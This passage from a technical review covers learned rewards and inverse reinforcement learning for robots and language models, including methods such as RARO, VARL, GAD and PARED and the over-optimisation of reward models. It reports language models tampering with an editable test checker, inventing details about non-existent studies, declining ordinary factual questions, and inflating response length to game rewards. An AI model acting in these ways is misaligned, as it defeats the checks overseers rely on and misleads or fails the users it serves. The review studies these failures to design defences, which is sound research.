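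With demonstrations from a single environment, retraining on a learned reward did worse than transferring a cloned policy. This is evidence against the usual claim that a reward transfers better than a policy. Retraining on the reward did clearly better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the unevenly varied sets, the learner also had to choose which demonstrations to use.

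The learner chooses the environment expected to reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most. In a second test with 100 random mazes, this rule did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

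These environments are small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues did not test AIRL or neural-network rewards. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, also 2026) addresses the errors that remain in any reward estimate. Their method solves the equations of the old and new environments jointly, instead of estimating the reward first and then planning with it. This removes the first-order effect of errors from the old environment, and results on a simulator of sepsis treatment support the theory.

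### Is AIRL's transfer fragile?

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and others called the decomposability condition too idealised. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor transfer to an unsuitable learning algorithm. It compares PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), both for learning the reward and for training the new policy. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, while those learned with PPO transferred well, especially when SAC trained the new policy, which then performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. This held for three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long.

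They argue that SAC's bonus for randomness leaves a term from the old policy in the reward. In their proof, however, this term appears because the learner has the bonus and the expert doesn't. In Fu and colleagues' theory, both have the bonus and the term cancels. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the PPO recipe works than for this explanation of why it works.

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another:

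$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1.$$

This holds when the expert always ends up in the same group of states, wherever it starts. A three-state example shows why decomposability is not enough. The middle state leads to all three states with equal probability, and the agent can never leave either end state. The definition counts all three states as linked, but if chance alone decides where the agent goes, its behaviour does not reveal which end state has the higher reward.

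The new condition is not enough either. An expert who sometimes makes every possible move on the checkerboard satisfies it, yet the hidden bonus for white squares is still undetectable. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) shows that large random matrices almost always satisfy the condition and concludes that poor transfer comes from the learning algorithm, not from AIRL itself. The checkerboard example weakens this follow-up argument. A robot's movements are also far from random, since each position leads only to nearby ones.

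Some uses of AIRL don't aim at transfer. In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, Ishihara (2026) considers AIRL's adversarial training unstable and drops the value term h for a simulated speed-control task. Training became more stable, but the learned function approximates an advantage, which is the quantity that failed in the corridor when the door moved.

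### Retraining from scratch

The conditions in these theorems are hard to check on a real robot, but a team can test a reward directly by freezing g, discarding the old policy and training a new one from random weights in the original environment. The new policy should train on g alone, because the log-odds used in training also contain the old policy's action probabilities. The team also needs a measure of success other than the learned reward, such as the number of blocks lifted. Training a second new policy on a constant reward, as in the Hopper experiment, shows how much the task's ending rules contribute.

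If the new policy succeeds, the team can change the dynamics so that the old route fails, for example by putting the barrier on the table. To interpret the result, they can compare the new policy with the old one, without retraining, and with a policy trained on the true reward, if a simulator can supply that reward. In the maze, Fu and colleagues' state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between GAIL's old policy and a policy trained on the true reward. On the ant, it closed 51%. If training on the true reward also fails, the problem is probably the learning algorithm, as it may have been with PPO in some of the transfer tests.

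One success could be luck, so the test should include several new policies and, ideally, rewards from several separate training runs. Zhang and colleagues retrained on six saved versions of each reward and got consistently good results, but the versions came from a short period late in training. If performance rises and then collapses during retraining, the policy may have begun to exploit errors in the frozen reward.

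A reward that works in the original environment but not behind the barrier probably describes the expert's route as well as the goal. The team should move the barrier between recordings so that the expert has to reach the same block by different routes. More recordings of the same set-up won't separate the route from the goal.

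## Applying the method to language models

The demonstrations available for language models often show only the finished result, such as a poem, a corrected program, or the answer to a mathematics problem without the working. A recording of a robot arm lifting a block, by contrast, shows every step. A learned reward can help when the steps are missing because it can score a result without specifying how the model should produce it.

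### Prompts, responses and demonstrations

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and the episode is the response. Demonstrations are responses written by people or by a stronger model, and behavioural cloning on them is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

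Most of the methods below give the whole response a single score at the end. Adding steps therefore doesn't add reward by itself, which removes the usual cause of termination bias. Length can still affect the score, because a discriminator may learn to distinguish the expert's responses from the model's by their length.

The usual learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws several responses to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every response gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

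### What a learned reward can add to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains the model to continue the expert's text, but in use the model continues its own text. The theory of Foster and colleagues suggests that this mismatch matters less for words than for motor torques. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) found that the completions of a model fine-tuned on code differed more from the real ones as they grew longer. Some of this increase would occur even with a perfect model, because longer texts vary more, so the measurement does not show how much comes from compounding error.

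Training with a learned reward also gives different results from cloning when the model is too small to reproduce everything the expert does. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy expert whose ten possible outputs form several clusters, and a student that can represent only one cluster. Cloning spread the student's probability over all the outputs, including those between the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated it on a cluster the student could match.

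The strongest reason concerns the missing working. Let q be a question, a the expert's answer and z the reasoning that a model produces before answering. To raise the probability of a directly, training would have to add up every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q).$$

There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up. If a reward depends only on the answer, the model can try out some of them and learn from the scores of the answers they produce.

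*SeqGAN* (2017) trained a text generator by reinforcement learning, with a discriminator's score as the reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) adapted the soft Q-learning behind IQ-Learn to fine-tuning, and reported more varied outputs at the same or better task performance. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a classifier to recognise demonstrations. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), that classifier worked well for picking the best of several responses, but Sun and van der Schaar did not train the model and classifier against each other.

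### RARO: a reasoner and a critic

Reasoning models usually learn from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. One language model serves as both the policy and a *critic*, which replaces the discriminator. Each round has four steps.

1. The policy receives a batch of questions and produces reasoning and an answer for each, 16 times over.
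2. The critic receives a question with two answers, the expert's and one of the policy's, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons in turn, then names the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0 if it picks the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.
4. A single GRPO update trains the model in both roles.

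The tie rewards determine how the game ends. A critic that is right with probability p earns p on average by choosing, so a tie pays better whenever p is below 0.55. Once the policy's answers match the expert's, choosing is a coin toss and the critic should declare a tie every time. The policy then earns a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1, which would be pure noise in its training signal. (For poetry, a tie earns the critic 0.5, exactly what a coin toss would.)

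In mathematics, the demonstrations are short final answers, so if the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic can't tell them apart and should declare a tie. If the answers differ, the policy's average reward exceeds 0.6 only if it fools the critic more than 60% of the time. The pair of answers therefore contains the information a verifier would use, although nobody tells the critic which answer is correct. Doing without a verifier would be harder for proofs or essays, because two good answers rarely match.

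Cai and colleagues derive the method from the likelihood of the expert's answers. If training maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a starting model π_ref, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{\,r(a,q)/\beta}.$$

The direction in which to change r so that this policy makes the expert's answers more likely is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla r(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

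The method raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers that of the policy's answers, as GAIL does. The derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time. The version with better results uses a critic that compares two answers and allows ties. These changes were added later for stability, and the derivation does not cover them.

### Which parts keep RARO stable

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the design by removing them one at a time and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

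| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | |
| No ties | 38.6% | |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | Very noisy rewards |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | Critic always declares a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Critic's reward swings widely after about 300 steps |

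Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of sharing one model is uncertain. The last three changes matter more, since each lowered accuracy below 37.7%, the accuracy of the best competing method without a verifier.

The replay buffer holds all past answers and supplies half of the critic's training pairs. Without it, the policy seems to cycle through a few tricks, returning to each one after the critic can no longer detect it.

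### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers come from GPT-5. The poetry task uses about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, each with a prompt that GPT-5 later wrote for it. GPT-5 also judges whether the model's poem is better than the original. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate for poetry. The "likelihood reward" is higher when the model's reasoning makes the expert's answer more likely.

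| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier brought on Countdown, and 60% on DeepMath. Fine-tuning made the DeepMath model slightly worse, probably because the demonstrations taught it to answer without working through the problem. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model was right 40.7% of the time regardless of its token limit, while RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. In its outputs, the RARO model tries combinations and rejects those that miss the target.

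RARO's critic can still choose between answers after training ends, when a GAIL discriminator is of little use. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to judge a knockout tournament between them, with four votes per match. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure left the poetry win rate at 25.0%.

The poetry result is the closest to RARO's purpose but also the least secure. A single language model judged the poems, the test set had 256 prompts, and the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training. RARO also needs more training steps than training with a verifier, and each step takes 15% to 32% longer.

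### VARL: a correctness check and a discriminator

Many tasks have a verifier that covers only part of what people want. A program can pass all its tests and still be unreadable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two sources of reward. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's responses, and multiplies its output by the result of the check:

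$$r = v\cdot D,$$

where v is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. The discriminator is a separate copy of the starting model with a classification layer on top.

The reward can be computed from only the features that the model should imitate, which a function φ extracts from each response. For program repair, φ only removes the reasoning. For stories, φ uses another language model to turn each story into a short description of its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

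### Why a product differs from a sum

Let α be the share of responses that pass. The average rewards under the two rules are

$$\mathbb{E}[v\cdot D]=\alpha\,\bar D_{\text{pass}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[v+D]=\alpha+\bar D,$$

where D̄_pass is the average score of the passing responses and D̄ the average of all responses. (Damani and colleagues write the first formula with an average over all responses, but the factorisation needs the restriction to those that pass.) Under the sum, a model can gain reward by improving the style of answers that are wrong. Under the product, style counts only in answers that pass.

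The difference is largest when the model can tamper with the check. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and gets a discriminator score of D = 0.5 whether or not it passes. Tampering always passes, but the discriminator detects it and gives it D = 0.02.

| Behaviour | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5p | 0.5 + p |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Tampering earns more reward than honest work only when p is below 0.04 under the product, but whenever p is below 0.52 under the sum. A model that can solve a fifth of the problems honestly therefore has an incentive to tamper only under the sum.

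Damani and colleagues found that the two rules performed about equally well on program repair, but on a puzzle with a checker that the model could alter, the sum still gave positive reward to responses that cheated. However, the researchers weighted the sum's two terms equally. In the example above, doubling the weight of D would also lower the sum's threshold to 0.04. The product's advantage is that it doesn't require finding the right weight, which depends on how well the discriminator recognises cheating.

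Using the product requires a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. If every response to a prompt fails, they all get a reward of 0, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

The discriminator's factor must also never be negative. If the second factor were the log-odds, a correct response with D = 0.17 would receive a reward of −1.59, which is lower than the 0 for an incorrect response. Damani and colleagues therefore use D itself, which lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to yet another divergence between the model and the demonstrations.

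Several measures keep the training stable. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. Its negative examples are only responses that passed the check, half of them recent and half sampled at random from all earlier ones. The discriminator is also not updated when it already classifies 80% of the latest batch correctly.

### Bug fixes and stories

For program repair, the demonstrations were 22,000 Python fixes that people submitted in programming competitions. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. A model trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but it rewrote whole programs even though it was prompted not to. Fine-tuning and a discriminator without the test results both produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy.

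For stories, the demonstrations were 25,000 popular responses to writing prompts on Reddit. As the "check", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the model's story was better than the human one. A different model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judgement alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories were much closer to the human mix of tones and styles.

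The choice of features strongly affected the results. When the discriminator was given the stories themselves, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the model's stories then fluctuated during training, and the judge preferred them less often. The short descriptions removed the information about length, but they also included another model's assessments of plot holes and clichés. Some of the improvement in quality may therefore come from those assessments rather than from the human stories.

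### A checker that the model can alter

The third task tests whether demonstrations can discourage cheating. The model receives a Countdown puzzle as two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and must return both. It should leave the test unchanged, but it can cheat by rewriting the test so that any solution passes. The language model o4-mini produced the demonstrations, 10% of which included this cheat. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test.

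VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the original test did, and the trained model cheated in about 1% of its responses. The three baselines trained on the test that the model returned, and the models trained this way cheated more than 96% of the time. Two of the baselines had penalties of different strengths for diverging from the fine-tuned model, and the third had a penalty weight of 0.

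The penalty had so little effect because it was small compared with the reward gained by cheating. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats once in a hundred responses. A policy that always cheats, in the same way, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from that model. At the strongest weight tested, 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while cheating raises the reward from about 0.2 to 1. Damani and colleagues make the related point that a response can cheat and still consist mostly of tokens the fine-tuned model would have chosen.

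VARL's low rate of cheating is harder to explain. If a share h of the model's passing responses cheat, the best discriminator gives cheating a score of 0.1/(0.1 + h), because a tenth of the demonstrations also cheat. When h is 0.9, cheating scores 0.10 and honest solutions score 0.90. This fits what happened around step 30, when cheating briefly became common and then disappeared. But when h is 0.01, cheating scores 0.91 and honest solutions score 0.48, which should push the policy back towards cheating.

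The discriminator's store of old responses may have prevented cheating from returning, since it keeps examples from when the model cheated often. Training may also have been too short for it to return, because one pass through the 15,000 puzzles takes only about 117 updates. A longer run would show whether the cheating rate stays at 1%. Until then, it is safer to remove the demonstrations that cheat than to rely on the discriminator to ignore them.

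### GAD: imitating a model that gives only text

The expert can also be a stronger language model. Developers call this *distillation*, and the standard methods compare the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each token. The owner of a closed model usually supplies only text. Ye and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), therefore trains a discriminator on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student. It gives each response a score s and minimises

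$$-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{teacher}}-s_{\text{student}}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the teacher's response scores 2 points higher than the student's, σ of the difference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. This loss worked better than GAIL's, which labels each response separately. The student's reward is the score of its own response.

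The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations. In an initial warm-up, the student learned by fine-tuning and the discriminator learned to recognise the student's responses. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave three students on new prompts of the same kind. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
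| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GAD also did better than fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts and with two Llama student models. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's responses more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

The largest student scored higher than its teacher, which is somewhat suspicious. Its responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same student before training. Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the student's original response lengths, but on these prompts all five students' responses became longer. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so longer responses may account for part of the gain.

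Length became a much bigger problem when Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a frozen student and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps, the student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

The balance between the two networks also affects the results. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning. A discriminator larger than the student brought no improvement. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that GAD's reward depends on which of the student's responses serve as negatives. It adds persistent comparisons to stabilise the reward while the student keeps learning from fresh responses.

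### EBFT: matching features without a discriminator

Jelassi and colleagues avoid the contest between two networks. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), makes a frozen copy of the starting model and uses its internal activations, from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, as a list of features φ. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's completions and the features of the real text. With n completions ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ and the real continuation y, the reward for completion j is

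$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k).$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other completions. A completion with a similarity of 0.9 to the real text and 0.95 to the others gets a reward of 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1. One with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 gets 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, although it is less similar to the real text. If the model kept producing one high-scoring phrase, the second term would grow until the phrase no longer received a high reward.

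Training used completions of only eight tokens. The method can start a completion anywhere in a text, so it also works on raw code with no question attached. The table gives each method's best results. Accuracy is the share of coding problems solved when the model always chooses the most probable token, and prediction loss measures how poorly the model predicts unseen text. The translation score is COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The last row uses unit tests for code and word overlap with a reference for translation.

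| Training | Coding questions, accuracy | Coding questions, prediction loss | Raw code, accuracy | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 | 47.3% | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 | 50.4% | 0.717 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 54.8% | 0.725 |
| Automatic check | 53.5% | 0.774 | – | 0.697 |

EBFT roughly matched training on unit tests, without running any tests. Training on the tests did slightly better, at 52.9% against 50.8%, when the model had first been fine-tuned and drew a single answer at random. EBFT also predicted unseen answers to coding questions better than fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning trains the model to do that. Training on the tests made prediction much worse.

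The features need not be very good. Random weights in the frozen network lowered performance only modestly, and a larger network brought no clear benefit. Damani and colleagues object that a fixed set of features limits what the model can match, while a discriminator can learn to detect whatever difference remains. This flexibility is also a risk, since the discriminator in their own story experiment learned to detect differences in length.

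### What each method needs, and what it has shown

| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | A model that can reason as a critic | 7 billion parameters | 54.4% on Countdown, against 57.7% with a verifier |
| VARL | A check or judge, and sometimes a choice of features | 8 billion | Accuracy of 60% with about 1% cheating, when the check alone led to almost constant cheating |
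| GAD | Teacher responses to the training prompts | 14 billion | Higher judge scores than fine-tuning for all five students, but longer responses |
| EBFT | A frozen copy of the starting model | 7 billion | 54.8% on coding questions, against 48.3% with fine-tuning |

The experiments used different tasks and starting models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. All the models are small by current standards, and Cai et al. and Jelassi et al. both list testing larger models as future work.

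The results seem to conflict on whether a discriminator can teach a model to be correct. RARO's critic raised accuracy on mathematics without any check on the answers, but VARL's discriminator, used alone, did not improve program repair. This may be because RARO's critic reasons before giving its verdict and is given the expert's answer alongside the policy's. When Cai and colleagues removed either feature, most of RARO's lead over fine-tuning disappeared. VARL's discriminator had neither, and it is easier to recognise that an edit is small than that it is correct. Training the repair model against a critic that reasons about the expert's fix and the model's fix together would test whether these features explain the difference.

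## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the reward

When Ye and colleagues stopped updating GAD's discriminator, the student model's responses became far too long. This is an example of *reward exploitation*, in which a policy obtains a high learned reward without doing the task. Any learned reward contains errors, and a policy trained on it tends to exploit them.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

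Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, so the policy soon reaches states that the reward's training data do not cover. Suppose a success classifier for the robot arm wrongly accepts one in 10,000 unfamiliar poses. An ordinary test set would probably not reveal this, but an arm that tries a million such poses will encounter about 100 errors. If one of those wrongly accepted poses is easier to reach than a real lift, the policy will learn to reach it instead of lifting. The arm that blocked the camera's view in Xu and Denil's stacking task was exploiting an error of this kind.

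*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines exploitation relative to a base policy. A learned or hand-written reward is a reasonable *proxy* if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, though elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. A policy trained on the proxy exploits it if the policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Training self-driving cars to maximise average speed broke this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy.

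### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and a language model then trains on its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more labels than people could affordably supply, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

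The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it vanishes at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage.

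Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed and both average zero, a response with proxy score x̂ has an expected true reward of

$$\hat x\;\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. But in this model a higher score still means a better response, so noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

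*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and fitted it with the formula used for reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the reward has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

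$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows. The allowance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40%. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely, but these experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

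The gold score can level off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026; neither is the Wang or Du of UID) found this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* when they trained small language models with a standard KL penalty. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, and nearly all the gain in proxy score after that was unmatched.

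Their most useful result comes from comparing two proxies, one trained from Qwen and the other from Llama, that were both 79.8% accurate. Neither proxy checked facts, but they favoured different kinds of bad answer. Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not show which of its flaws a policy will exploit.

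### PARED: a reward with eight named inputs

A reward with few inputs makes exploitation easier to trace. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply GAIL's scheme to language models but reduce each response to eight numbers:

- a score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both from the language model Gemma 3 27B;
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical topic model finds in the text;
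- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. Writing φ for the eight features and P₂(φ) for the expanded list, the reward for a response is

$$r=\log D,\qquad D=\sigma\big(w^{\top}P_2(\phi)+b\big).$$

Anyone can read the weights w and see what raises the score.

The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, and a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to answer both. Training used GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. In the standard version, called PARED, the discriminator retrains on recent responses with every batch. These responses and their matching demonstrations receive half the weight, and the initial data receives the other half. Comparison policies were trained on a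 discriminator that was frozen after its first fit.

The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
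| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model lost about 21 points when trained on the frozen eight-feature reward. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, the average response length ended at 648 tokens.

Longer responses earned more reward because the frozen discriminator for adults gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75. If we ignore the products of length with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds D/(1 − D) by about ten. For a response with D = 0.5, this would raise D to 0.91 and the reward from −0.69 to −0.09. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, so it would take a divergence of about 60 to cancel that gain, and the penalty did little to discourage longer responses.

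The fine-tuned model was probably more vulnerable because its outputs already resembled the demonstrations. The discriminator had few real differences to learn from, and small accidental differences can still receive large weights. When training started from the original model, whose outputs were easier to distinguish from the demonstrations, the frozen reward did not cause this growth in length.

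### Reading the AUC

Wiliński and colleagues also tracked the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on held-out data. This is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random response from the policy. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a policy that imitates the expert perfectly also brings it to 0.5, but no lower.

Under the frozen reward, the AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's response outscored the demonstration in about 92% of pairs. A response can outscore the demonstration only by having more of some feature that the discriminator associates with the expert. If that feature is quality, the policy may have improved on the demonstrations, so a low AUC is a reason to check which feature changed. Here it was length, which differed from the demonstrations' by 950 to 990 tokens on average.

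With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54, while the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations', measured over all eight features together, roughly tripled during the same run. The AUC doesn't prove that the features match, because a logistic discriminator of this form compares only averages, squares and products and can miss other differences.

Despite the paper's title, no human wrote the demonstrations. One language model judged every comparison, and it may favour certain styles or lengths. The severe length growth appeared in one pair of training runs, and the reported margins of error do not cover variation between runs. The learned reward did not always perform best. Starting from a fine-tuned Gemma model, PARED reached 61.8%, while training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. On Qwen, PARED scored higher.

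### What each defence costs and misses

| Defence | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the reward | Fresh policy data, and new labels where people supply them | Errors that the new data do not expose |
| Restricting the inputs | Someone has to choose the features | Any quality or fault outside them |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Less room for real improvement | Exploits that require only a small change |
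| Ensemble of rewards | Several networks to train or run | Errors that all members share |
| Early stopping | An independent measure of success | Exploits that the measure also rewards |
| Human checks | People's time | Rare faults, and faults people can't see |

Refitting the reward model has the best evidence. It corrected PARED's length problem, and VICE uses the same idea for robots. In RLHF, it means collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with a gold reward model. Each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

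Refitting can't correct an error that the features don't capture. If one response cites a real study and another an invented one, but both have the same eight feature values, PARED will give them the same reward however often it refits. Adding a feature that detects invented studies would help only if the demonstrations show the difference. Few of the prompts that Wang and colleagues trained on are about things that don't exist, so more data from the same prompts would rarely contrast inventing an answer with admitting ignorance. The team would need demonstrations written for questions about such things.

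For PARED's fine-tuned model, removing length from the discriminator's inputs worked nearly as well as refitting the discriminator. With length removed, further training of the discriminator made little difference. But a reward that doesn't measure length can't teach a policy to be brief, and the policy may still exploit the remaining inputs.

The value of a KL penalty is disputed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward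 models they measured did not appear to have such errors. A more ordinary weakness is that the penalty does little to discourage exploits that barely change the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a flattering tone. The KL penalties in Damani and colleagues' tampering test also had little effect.

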